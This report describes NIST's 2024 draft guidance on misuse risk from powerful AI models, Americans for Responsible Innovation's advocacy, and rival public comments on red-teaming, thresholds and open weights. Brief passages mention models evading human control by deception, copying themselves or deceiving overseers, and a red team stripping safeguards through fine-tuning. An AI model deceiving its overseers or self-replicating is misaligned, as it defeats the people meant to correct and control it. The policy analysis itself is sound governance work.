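# Americans for Responsible Innovation's comments on NIST AI 800-1, the US guidance on AI misuse risk

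## The July 2024 draft guidance and what it asked of AI developers

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is draft US government guidance on how developers of powerful AI models can keep others from deliberately using the models to cause harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and voluntary guidance, released the first draft for public comment on July 26, 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, submitted comments. NIST released a second draft in January 2025.

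### Where the draft came from

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to write several sets of guidelines. One set was to help AI developers run red-team tests, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. That set had to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of "dual-use foundation models", roughly the most capable general-purpose models.

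A new office inside NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), drafted the guidance. The U.S. Department of Commerce had announced the institute in the same week as the order, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and had given it the job of evaluating the most advanced models and helping to develop standards for testing them. By mid-2024 AISI had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a consortium of 280 companies and other organizations to advise it. It had no statute authorizing it, and ARI and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) were among the groups then asking the Senate for one.

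### What voluntary guidance can compel

The draft guidance did not, on its own, legally require AI developers to do anything. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI program, told Congress in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that NIST is a "non-regulatory agency". Kelly said much the same of AISI five days after the draft came out, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

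The executive order attached one legal duty to NIST's work. Under the Defense Production Act, companies building potential dual-use foundation models had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The government could not use this duty to make a company act on the results. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

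Voluntary guidance can also become a practical requirement over time. The National Law Review describes a common path for NIST standards: companies adopt them, customers come to expect them, regulators of particular industries write them into their rules, and lawyers in negligence suits cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. This process is slow and uncertain, but it gives companies a reason to care about the wording of guidance they are free to ignore. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI development, so there was no general federal law to serve as an alternative.

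### Which models, which harms and whose job

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has several parts, and a model must meet all of them. It must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without human labels). It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It must apply across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

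- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model that could help build a weapon meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

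The size requirement is odd. The NTIA, another Commerce agency, noted that AI researchers often use "foundation model" without a minimum size. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024) covers harms including child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Yet AISI acknowledges in a note that people can also misuse many smaller, specialized models, such as some image generators, but excludes them.

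AISI confined the draft to misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It excluded bias, discrimination, "hallucination" (a model's confident false statements) and accidents that endanger the public. This narrowed the order's third example, evasion of human control. That phrase can describe a model acting against its developer's intentions, but the draft treated it only as something a malicious user might do with a model, under the phrase "aid deception and obfuscation".

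The guidance is written mainly for a model's initial developer because, in AISI's view, this company has the most control over what the model can do, who gets access and what safeguards protect it. A cloud provider that leads a model's release shares some of the responsibility. Companies that build products on the model, outside auditors and government agencies also have roles, but the draft contains no practices for them.

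### Seven reasons the risk is hard to measure

Before recommending anything, AISI listed seven obstacles to knowing how dangerous a model is:

1. Foundation models work in many fields, including some that their developers never considered, so developers struggle to foresee every misuse.
2. Performance on one task is weak evidence about performance on another, even a related one. A cheap early test may point to a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm.
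3. Developers cannot predict precisely how more data, computing power or parameters will change a model's abilities.
4. The link between a measured ability and real harm is often unclear. An attacker may also need physical equipment or a way to distribute a weapon, and may already have better tools than the model. Controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the developer does.
5. Methods for judging whether safeguards hold up in real conditions are immature.
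6. Some risks take rare expertise to assess. Knowledge of chemical and biological weapons is closely guarded, and AI companies may employ nobody who has it.
7. Testers cannot easily imitate real attackers, who may have more time or unusual skills. Some realistic tests would themselves be dangerous or unethical.

A worrying test result may overstate the danger because of the second and fourth obstacles, and a comforting one may understate it because of the fifth and seventh. Commenters with different aims could therefore use the same list. SIIA, a software industry association, drew on the limits of measurement to argue that AISI should label some practices "aspirational". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, welcomed the attention to these challenges in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

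### The seven objectives

The draft centers on seven objectives, with 21 practices divided among them. For each practice, AISI recommends how to carry it out and lists documents the developer could share as evidence. The practices are suggestions. A developer may use others, but AISI asks it to document them to a similar standard and explain why they work at least as well.

**Anticipate misuse.** Practice 1.1 is to keep a list of threat profiles, each naming a malicious actor, the task that actor wants to accomplish, and the model capabilities that would help. Practice 1.2 is to estimate the damage if the actor succeeds, including how far the model would increase the scale of the harm, cut its cost or make it more effective compared with other tools the actor could use. This added danger is called marginal risk. The developer should also consider defenses elsewhere in society that would stop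 the harm no matter how cheap the model made the attempt. Practice 1.3 is to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, based on those of similar existing models.

When planning under practice 2.1, the developer sets a risk threshold for each threat profile, which is the level of misuse risk it decides in advance is unacceptable. AISI tells developers to weigh a model's benefits when setting thresholds and to keep revising them, for instance when the expected benefits grow. It does not specify a level of risk that would be unacceptable for every developer.

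The draft asks developers to prevent theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, because safeguards are of little use if someone steals them. Practice 3.2 contains the draft's strongest instruction. Before developing a more dangerous model, a company should estimate the risk from theft, based on the model's expected capabilities and the probability of theft, and then "adjust or halt further development" until that risk falls within its thresholds. This matters most for a company whose safety plan depends on keeping the weights secret. A developer that plans to publish them faces its main decision at release.

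**Measure.** Under practice 4.1, a developer tests the model's capabilities. It may start with cheap, easy tests and stop there if they indicate that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but an inconclusive or worrying result calls for more precise and expensive ones. Testers should use a version of the model tuned for the task and connected to useful tools, since an attacker might build the same thing. Under practice 4.2, a red team then tries to defeat the safeguards. AISI wants the team to consist of outside experts who have no stake in the result and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the team has less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer should account for that when interpreting the results, and can make the team's task easier to compensate.

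**Releasing only within the threshold.** Under Practice 5.3, a company releases a model only if it has adequately managed the risk, and otherwise changes, delays or cancels the release. AISI suggests leaving a margin of safety, wider where the harm would be more severe or the estimate less certain. The method of release affects what the company can do afterwards. If customers reach the model through an API, a connection to the company's servers, the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) makes safeguards harder to maintain. Once the weights are public, taking them back is practically impossible.

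Under Practices 6.1 and 6.2, developers would monitor for misuse, with attention to users' privacy, and plan how to respond to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight, so for these models AISI could only suggest that developers consider other ways of spotting patterns of misuse and apply what they learn to later releases. Under Practice 6.3, developers would protect and reward employees who report problems. Practice 6.4 is a "safe harbor", a public promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they test the model in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. Practice 6.5 adds cash bounties for finding weaknesses.

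Objective 7 is to be open about misuse risk. Practice 7.1 is to publish regular transparency reports, for instance with each major version of a model. These should cover test methods and results, safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how the company makes release decisions, but leave out details that would help attackers. Practice 7.2 is to disclose the company's risk management practices to people who are independent of it and free to publicize its failings. Practice 7.3 is to send verified reports of misuse to incident databases.

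### One case from start to finish

Suppose a developer's current model writes good code and finds simple software flaws, and the developer fears that the next one will find serious flaws and exploit them. (The case and its numbers are invented.) This was a real concern in 2024. In the CSIS interview with Kelly, the host, Gregory Allen, described a chatbot instantly programming a game that he had once spent months learning to make. He asked whether models might give the same shortcut to would-be attackers who lack the skills. Kelly called that "a very fair description" of the risk.

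The developer writes a threat profile of a criminal group with little technical skill that breaks into company networks for ransom. This choice affects the steps that follow. If the developer had chosen a foreign intelligence service instead, the model might add less to what the attacker could already do, but the attacker would be far better at stealing the weights. Under practice 3.2, that could mean halting development until security improved. Because it chose the criminal group, the developer judges theft unlikely and continues development.

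The developer then decides that it will not release a model that lets such a group carry out attacks it could not manage with the tools it already has. In testing, the new model completes 12 of 40 practice break-ins, compared with 4 for the developer's current model and 10 for a competitor's open-weight model. Whether the new model crosses the threshold depends on the comparison, because it completes three times as many break-ins as its predecessor but adds little to what the competitor's model can do. AISI's wording favors comparing it with the competitor's model if the criminals could really get that model working, and the developer has to judge whether they could.

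An outside red team then spends four weeks attacking the safeguards. It fails to get past them through the ordinary API, but it removes them in two days when it is allowed to fine-tune the model. The developer releases the model through the API, with monitoring and without fine-tuning.

Another company with identical results might publish the weights, reasoning that a model nearly as capable is already free to download. A third might decide that four weeks of failed attacks prove too little and hold the model back for another six months. All three could document their reasoning and truthfully say they had followed the draft. The tests leave less to disagree about, but the decision still depends on which attacker the company imagined, what it compared the model with and how much risk it chose to accept. AISI relies on disclosure to check these judgments, but the company also decides what to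 publish and who sees the rest.

### The request for comments

AISI invited comments on any part of the draft in NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), a Federal Register notice of August 8, and added five optional questions. It asked what practical obstacles developers would face, how the guidance should address different kinds of release and models that handle images or audio as well as text, and how it could better reflect the role of real-world monitoring in judging risk. It also asked how companies could document their work usefully without revealing trade secrets, and how the guidance could help developers and their partners work together.

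The deadline for comments was September 9, 2024, at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. AISI did not accept confidential submissions and said it would post all relevant comments received on time. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

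## ARI's comments and its position on the AI Safety Institute

Searches have not found the text of ARI's filing on the first draft, so the changes it asked AISI to make are unknown. In 2024, ARI asked Congress to fund AISI and establish it in law as a source of voluntary standards and testing. By May 2026, ARI wanted the government to require tests of the most powerful models before companies released them.

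### Founders, funding and first proposals

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the organization's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson, the president, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and former Under Secretary of the Army. Gastfriend, the executive director, is a tech entrepreneur. Their stated mission is to help US policymakers develop a framework for governing new technologies that protects the public "while continuing to foster innovation".

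When ARI launched publicly in March 2024, Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* reported that ARI's founders had supplied the seed money. ARI now lists other donors too, including Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and Inclusive Abundance Action. It says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Many AI companies signed ARI's 2024 letters, but by ARI's account, none of them paid for its work.

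ARI launched with proposals adapted from other regulated industries. It proposed a board to oversee outside audits of AI, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies, and rules on who could train models on US cloud computers, modeled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. ARI also wanted more money for NIST. According to Axios' summary, NIST would probably become the leading federal AI regulator. That role would have been a big change for an agency with no regulatory powers, and ARI did not ask for it in the letters it organized that year.

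### Three letters to Congress in 2024

In the first letter, on April 23, 2024, ARI and four other groups asked congressional appropriators to meet NIST's request for $48 million for AI research, standards and testing in the next fiscal year, and objected to recent cuts in the agency's budget. The other organizers were BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. According to *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024), more than 90 organizations signed, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These groups disagree about a great deal, but a bigger budget for NIST placed no obligation on any of them, which probably made the letter easier to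 sign.

ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led the second letter, sent on July 29, three days after AISI released the first draft. Fifty groups signed it. They asked the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees to give AISI a basis in law. The draft was about weapons and cyberattacks, but the passages that the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the letter are mostly about business adoption. The signers argued that many companies were holding back from AI partly because they worried about the risks of implementing it, and that AISI could help those unable to develop their own benchmarks.

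On October 21, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) wrote again, this time to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. They asked the leaders to combine two bipartisan bills that had cleared committee, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and pass the result before the end of the year. The law would authorize and fund an institute focused on research and on testing models before deployment. They warned that without it, other countries that were setting up their own institutes might write the rules. The letter did not ask Congress to make companies submit their models for testing.

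Carson emphasized the same limit in ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, saying the government had to lead on "voluntary standards and testing". He called authorizing AISI the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. More than 60 organizations had signed, including Anthropic and Google, neither of which had signed in April. Congress adjourned without passing either bill.

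SIIA, one of the October signers, had wanted AISI to label some of the draft's practices "aspirational", so an organization could support the institute and still object to its guidance. ARI's leading role in the campaign is therefore poor evidence of its views on any particular practice in the draft.

### The case for AISI under a new administration

In January 2025, the month NIST released the second draft, ARI was still seeking the funding. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) put the outstanding request at $47.7 million. The memo argued that NIST does foundational work that no single company has enough reason to do, such as developing standards for measuring what models can do. It compared this work to the government's role in the early internet, when a defense research agency created the network and protocols that private companies later built on.

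The memo also said that NIST had received $10 million to set up AISI in fiscal year 2024, but that its overall budget had fallen by more than 10 percent and its backlog of building repairs had grown. Robusto wrote that if this continued, NIST would have to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. The Senate Appropriations Committee had agreed to fund NIST's request in full, while the House proposal fell $83.5 million short.

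According to the memo, NIST's achievements included voluntary guidelines that shape practice at the world's largest companies. The memo did not estimate how much those guidelines had changed what the companies did, and it did not mention NIST AI 800-1.

President Trump took office that month, and his administration asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) responded on March 14 with 26 recommendations. The first was to empower AISI to protect national security. AISI would regularly assess whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and it would evaluate foreign models such as China's DeepSeek R1. It would send its findings to the National Security Council and the White House science office. ARI now put security first, but it still wanted AISI funded and still argued that businesses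 would adopt AI more widely if it were reliable.

Several of the recommendations deal with problems that the first draft had left to developers:

- **Weapons.** AI companies with government contracts would have to show that their most advanced models had robust safeguards against helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction.
- **Theft of model weights.** US intelligence agencies would help companies defend themselves and offer regular practice break-ins. Companies could decline, but the government could then deny them defense contracts and other sensitive work.
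- **Employees who report danger.** Whistleblowers would have protection even when the activity they reported was not clearly illegal.
- **Incidents.** Companies would have a confidential channel for telling policymakers about harmful behavior by AI. Using it would be voluntary.

ARI was therefore already asking for some binding requirements in early 2025, but mostly as conditions of government contracts, so a company that did not want the contracts could ignore them. The weapons requirement also needed a test, and ARI suggested one called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. As its name implies, that test measures a stand-in for the danger, so it has a limitation AISI had listed in the first draft, that a measured ability may be a poor predictor of real harm.

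NIST closed comments on the second draft the day after ARI sent these recommendations. No ARI comment on that draft has turned up.

ARI also publicized a letter in which more than 20 startup founders and executives asked the new administration to support AISI and NIST. In *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST, small tech*, MacKenzie quoted Gastfriend as saying that such programs were "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

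When the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, ARI welcomed the news. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports Carson as saying that the institute's "core mission" would continue under the new name and that lawmakers now had to give it enough "resources and authority". Carson did not say whether "authority" meant a basis in law, as ARI had sought in 2024, or the power to make companies cooperate.

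### The turn to required testing

ARI was much more explicit in May 2026, when the White House was preparing an executive order on checking advanced models before release. "Voluntary commitments will not cut it", Carson said in an ARI statement. He wanted mandatory standards, audits and testing before deployment.

On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) set out the details in a letter to President Trump. Carson, who signed it, argued that Claude Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, had made the existing voluntary, developer-led oversight inadequate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements with CAISI to have their models tested, and he took this as a sign that the industry no longer thought its own discretion was enough. The agreements can also support the opposite conclusion, since three large companies had accepted testing without a law.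 But they do not show what would happen if a company refused testing or withdrew after a bad result, which is when a legal requirement would matter most.

In its letter, ARI proposed choosing which companies to review by how much they spend or earn. A developer would qualify if it had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models (the most advanced ones) in the past 12 months, or if it built such models and earned at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI reasoned that a system's abilities now depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on the model alone, such as the first draft's minimum parameter count, would soon be out of date.

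ARI's approach would spare small companies, as ARI intended, but it would also miss those with dangerous specialized models. President Biden's 2023 order could have covered some of these models because it set a lower computing threshold for biological models, one that costs a small fraction of $100 million to reach.

The reviews would cover cyberattacks and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI suggested that the administration also consider models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or cause harm on their own. This list went well beyond the draft's focus on misuse.

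For enforcement, ARI suggested three steps that the administration could take at once:

1. NIST and CAISI would develop the test methods, benchmarks and formats for disclosure.
2. Companies would need to complete the tests and get approval for release in order to win federal contracts.
3. AI companies would have to report to the government on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act.

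ARI was in effect asking Trump to bring back a version of the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had rescinded 16 months earlier. It acknowledged that a later president could reverse a new order just as easily, and urged Congress to write the system into law. It also wanted Congress to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

CAISI would have "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role" until Congress created a dedicated agency. ARI had consistently wanted NIST's experts to develop the tests, and it had asked Congress since 2024 to give their work a permanent legal basis. In 2026 it added a call for a separate body with the power to punish companies that did not comply. This was less of a reversal than it seems from the 2024 letters, because ARI had favored some binding rules since its launch. Those letters needed the signatures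 of companies that the rules would have covered, which may be why ARI asked for so little in them.

The letter also included protections against abuse of the reviews. Independent researchers would take part alongside experts from the leading companies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine the process. Reviewers would step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. That rule would not address pressure from the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

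Trump's June order made the reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Carson called the order's policies "positive steps forward" and asked Congress to make them mandatory. In September, he again urged Congress to act in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026), this time citing AI developers' own calls to slow down.

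## How other commenters differed

Commenters on the first draft disagreed most about open-weight models and what a company should do when it cannot tell how dangerous its model is. Trade associations and free-market groups generally thought AISI had asked for too much caution, while safety researchers thought it had relied too heavily on uncertain estimates and on companies' own judgment. ARI's position on these disputes is unknown.

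### Open-weight models and marginal risk

On July 30, 2024, four days after AISI released its draft, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to leave them unrestricted for now and keep gathering evidence, so that the government could respond quickly to specific risks.

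NTIA judged these models by their marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that publishing the weights adds. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, summarized NTIA's three conditions for counting a risk or benefit:

1. Its size differs between open and closed models.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models or for technologies outside AI.
3. It comes from future models, over and above those already released.

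The benefits NTIA had in mind included wider participation in AI research, less market control by a few large companies, and the ability to use a model without sharing data.

Several groups complained that AISI had ignored this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned of "unnecessary fragmentation" and asked NIST for a crosswalk, a comparison that would make the two documents consistent. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, asked NIST to adopt NTIA's standard explicitly. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a filing from a technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) called the two positions "irreconcilable" and proposed separate guidance for open and closed models.

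The complaint is mostly wrong about the comparison, because Practice 1.2 already asked developers to compare a model with the "alternative resources" available to an attacker. Jung did not mention that practice, and instead found "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis" in Practices 1.3 and 4.1, where AISI suggested comparing models to predict or measure what a new one can do. Jung also wrote that AISI mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote, but Practice 2.1 told developers to weigh them when setting thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a nonprofit supported by AI companies, read the draft more accurately. It quoted Practice 1.2, welcomed it, and noted only that AISI "stops short" of calling the comparison marginal risk.

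Princeton CITP (2024), a group of researchers at the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, had a better objection. Under AISI's guidance, a developer compares a model early on with what attackers can already get, but the comparison affects the release decision only through the thresholds. AISI's release practices do not include asking how much publishing the weights would add to what attackers already have. The Princeton researchers wanted the decision to focus on that question. If the answer was "very little", the developer could consider alternatives to delaying release, such as helping likely targets defend themselves. They added that attackers can sometimes gain as much by running an existing model with more computing power as by switching to a new generation.

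This approach also has a weakness, because the Princeton researchers would update the comparison as stronger open models appear. Each release would raise the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk even if each one added little.

Commenters also disagreed about what to do when evidence is missing. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2024) supported the draft overall but asked AISI to affirm that its practices should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) argued that if nobody can measure a powerful model's abilities well, the danger of underestimating them may outweigh the benefits of release, and the company may need to choose a form of release it can reverse, such as an API. AISI's position was closer to MIRI's, since it suggested a wider margin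 of safety where risks were less certain.

NTIA's report was about what the government should restrict, so it does not settle this question. A company can have good reason to hold back a particular model even when the government lacks the evidence for a ban. "Irreconcilable" was therefore too strong a word, although the two agencies did differ in emphasis.

Supporters of open models had practical objections as well. The AI Alliance pointed out that developers of open models cannot withdraw access or monitor every user, and said that trying to do so would involve them in the operations of independent businesses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that AISI had assumed models are centrally controlled and had placed a disproportionate burden on all but a few very large companies.

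AISI had made some allowances, asking for protection against theft only where secrecy was necessary to manage the risk, and for monitoring "where possible". But of the five kinds of safeguard in its appendix, only changes to a model's training clearly suit a model whose weights will be public. The others involve blocking misuse, limiting access or stopping development.

Mozilla proposed that AISI define "gradients of access", running from a chat window to a local download, and list the risks of each level. Practice 5.1 of the guidance already contained a short version, which distinguished ordinary API use, fine-tuning through an API and access to the weights.

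Separate treatment for open models could mean stricter treatment. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, also asked for separate treatment in their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They wanted developers to assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and not to publish them if the model was more capable than every existing one.

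### Thresholds and when to stop

Schuett and colleagues thought AISI should not rely on risk thresholds for release decisions, because estimates of the probability and severity of harm were still too unreliable. They preferred to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that a model may exceed only with adequate safeguards.

A company might, for example, decide what chance of a biological attack it would accept. It would then study how much a model helps people with relevant tasks and work out which test results would suggest that level of danger. Only models that scored above that level would need safeguards before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using capability thresholds in 2024, according to Schuett and colleagues.

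They acknowledged that tests of ability can also mislead. A model might do well on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test ARI later suggested, only because it had memorized the answers. Still, they considered such tests more reliable than direct estimates of risk.

MIRI thought the uncertainty might be too great for measurements to guide action usefully, and it objected to companies setting their own thresholds. At a minimum, it wanted independent experts and the public to scrutinize the thresholds. Ideally, qualified third parties would set or approve them. Its example of a numerical threshold was that a company would not release a model if the release had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to over 1,000 deaths.

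MIRI admitted that nobody had a good way to tell whether a model had crossed such a line. A published number would make a company's tolerance for risk easier to criticize, but the company could still choose assumptions that kept its estimate below the limit. For the most severe risks, MIRI therefore wanted an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues also recommended safety cases, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and noted that the nuclear and aviation industries use them. But they proposed internal review with outside input "where appropriate", which would leave the company more control over the verdict.

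MIRI also asked for "red lines", meaning firm commitments to halt development or limit release if a model reached specified abilities. NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, thought AISI had already gone too far by writing "Stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk". It argued that similar caution toward earlier technologies would have prevented much of the country's industrial development.

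NetChoice was quoting a heading from AISI's table of example safeguards. In the milder text beside it, AISI wrote that "it may be appropriate" to change the plan significantly or not develop the model if other safeguards are not enough. The instruction in Practice 3.2 to "adjust or halt" development would have been better evidence for NetChoice, but it concerns only the risk from theft.

NetChoice also argued that existing laws regulate AI in health care, lending, education and other fields. This is a fair reply to claims that AI is unregulated, but the laws it listed mainly concern privacy, discrimination, deception and the rules of particular industries. They do little to address the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

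ICLE objected to the term "dual-use", arguing that almost any tool can do harm. It said that even encryption would fit the definition's language about evading human control. ICLE overlooked the rest of the definition, which covers only broadly trained models with tens of billions of parameters.

ICLE was more persuasive about the limits of regulators' knowledge. It argued that regulators may be asking the wrong questions and should therefore treat regulation as a "discovery process" and concentrate on harms already observed. This works well when the first harms are small enough to learn from and correct, but less well for a weapon that could kill thousands of people on first use, or for published model weights, which nobody can take back.

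### Who is responsible

Commenters with otherwise different views thought AISI's focus on a model's initial developer was too narrow. Linda Moore, president of TechNet, an association of technology executives, said the guidance "falls short in clarifying" the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. SIIA (2024) argued that measuring misuse depends heavily on who is using a model and how, which the original developer may not know.

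The AI Alliance illustrated the point with summarization. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch options and summarizing potential threats from a terrorist organization are the same technical task but carry different risks. The company that builds the application knows which use it is for. ICLE drew a similar conclusion from the legal idea of the "least-cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most efficiently.

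That principle does not always favor the developer. When a criminal uses a model through the developer's own API, the developer can see the requests and close the account, so it may well be able to stop the harm at the lowest cost. When the criminal uses another company's application, that company may be better placed to act. If the weights are public, the criminal can bypass both companies.

Princeton CITP looked further downstream, at what it called "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker would use a model's output. For disinformation, that usually means a social media platform. For cyberattacks, it may mean the software that runs critical infrastructure. Princeton CITP still gave developers a part in defending these places. A developer could give maintainers of important software early access to a model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It could also give social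 media platforms a tool for detecting text from its model, even if it didn't release the tool to the public.

Only some of the groups that wanted guidance for deployers also wanted to reduce the developer's duties. The AI Alliance was one, and it warned against making developers "micromanage" what others do with their models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wanted NIST to add safety recommendations specific to third parties under each of the seven objectives before implementing the guidance.

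In a joint filing, the civil liberties group CDT and the research institute Data & Society (2024) called for developers to do more. Deployers often adapt models in ways that bypass the original safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, so the two groups wanted developers to explain how fragile those safeguards were. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers also consider restricting how other companies could alter their models.

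The draft asked developers to tell deployers what steps to take against misuse. In January 2025, AISI expanded its guidance for other companies in the supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

### Whether the science supports the practices

SIIA wanted technical guidance on every practice and proposed labeling any practice without it "aspirational". The AI Alliance similarly complained that AISI expected companies to apply safety protocols that did not yet exist, and it asked NIST to recommend research to develop them.

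AISI called its seven objectives "aspirational", but not its 21 practices. Extending the word to some practices would have warned regulators and customers that nobody yet knew how to carry out those practices reliably, but it would also have given companies an easy reason to skip them. MIRI and SIIA agreed that the draft needed to separate what was feasible from what was only a goal. MIRI worried that people would trust weak tests too much, while SIIA worried that companies would face impossible demands.

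Stanford HAI focused on improving the tests. The draft asked developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but Stanford considered this instruction too vague. It cited the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that only three of 14 major developers had evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. Stanford wanted AISI to specify what developers should report, including the prompts, model settings, data preparation and any other models used to grade the answers. It also wanted developers to release their code and test data where possible.

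Stanford cited a study in which changing only the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A poor score may therefore mean that the testers used the wrong format, so Stanford recommended treating test performance as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Stanford also wanted developers to support evaluations that outside researchers design, because researchers who only reproduce a company's tests are limited to what the company chose to test. It asked AISI to strengthen the safe harbor in Practice 6.4 by clearly defining good-faith research and letting researchers appeal when a company accuses them of breaking its terms of service.

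The Frontier Model Forum warned that publishing details of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers, and that published questions could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. It suggested publishing some questions and keeping others hidden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to clarify that companies need not make their documentation public, whereas MIRI wanted it to be public by default, with exceptions for dangerous information.

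Stanford's and the Forum's positions were closer than they may appear. Stanford accepted partial release where there were good reasons for secrecy, and AISI had asked for only a "representative subset" of the test data. Stanford's proposals would have made bad tests easier to detect, but they would not have provided an established method for estimating the risk of real harm from a test score, which SIIA found missing.

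### Scope and force

MIRI accepted that this guidance covered only misuse, but said it looked forward to future guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It also pointed out that these risks overlap with misuse, because a malicious user may run a powerful model without proper precautions or use it to speed up unsafe AI development.

Several commenters wanted more attention to AI agents, systems that take actions over time with little human instruction. Princeton CITP asked developers to test whether agents could carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human help. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to monitor an agent's effects on its surroundings, because its outputs alone might not reveal misuse. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised the possibility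 of misuse spreading through networks of agents.

Other critics objected that the draft excluded bias and discrimination. CDT and Data & Society argued that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate, and that some harms the draft did cover fall unequally. Intimate images made without consent, for example, disproportionately affect women and LGBTQ+ people. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) added that an attacker could introduce biases into a model used in financial services and destabilize markets. EPIC also wanted red teams to test for weaknesses that expose personal data.

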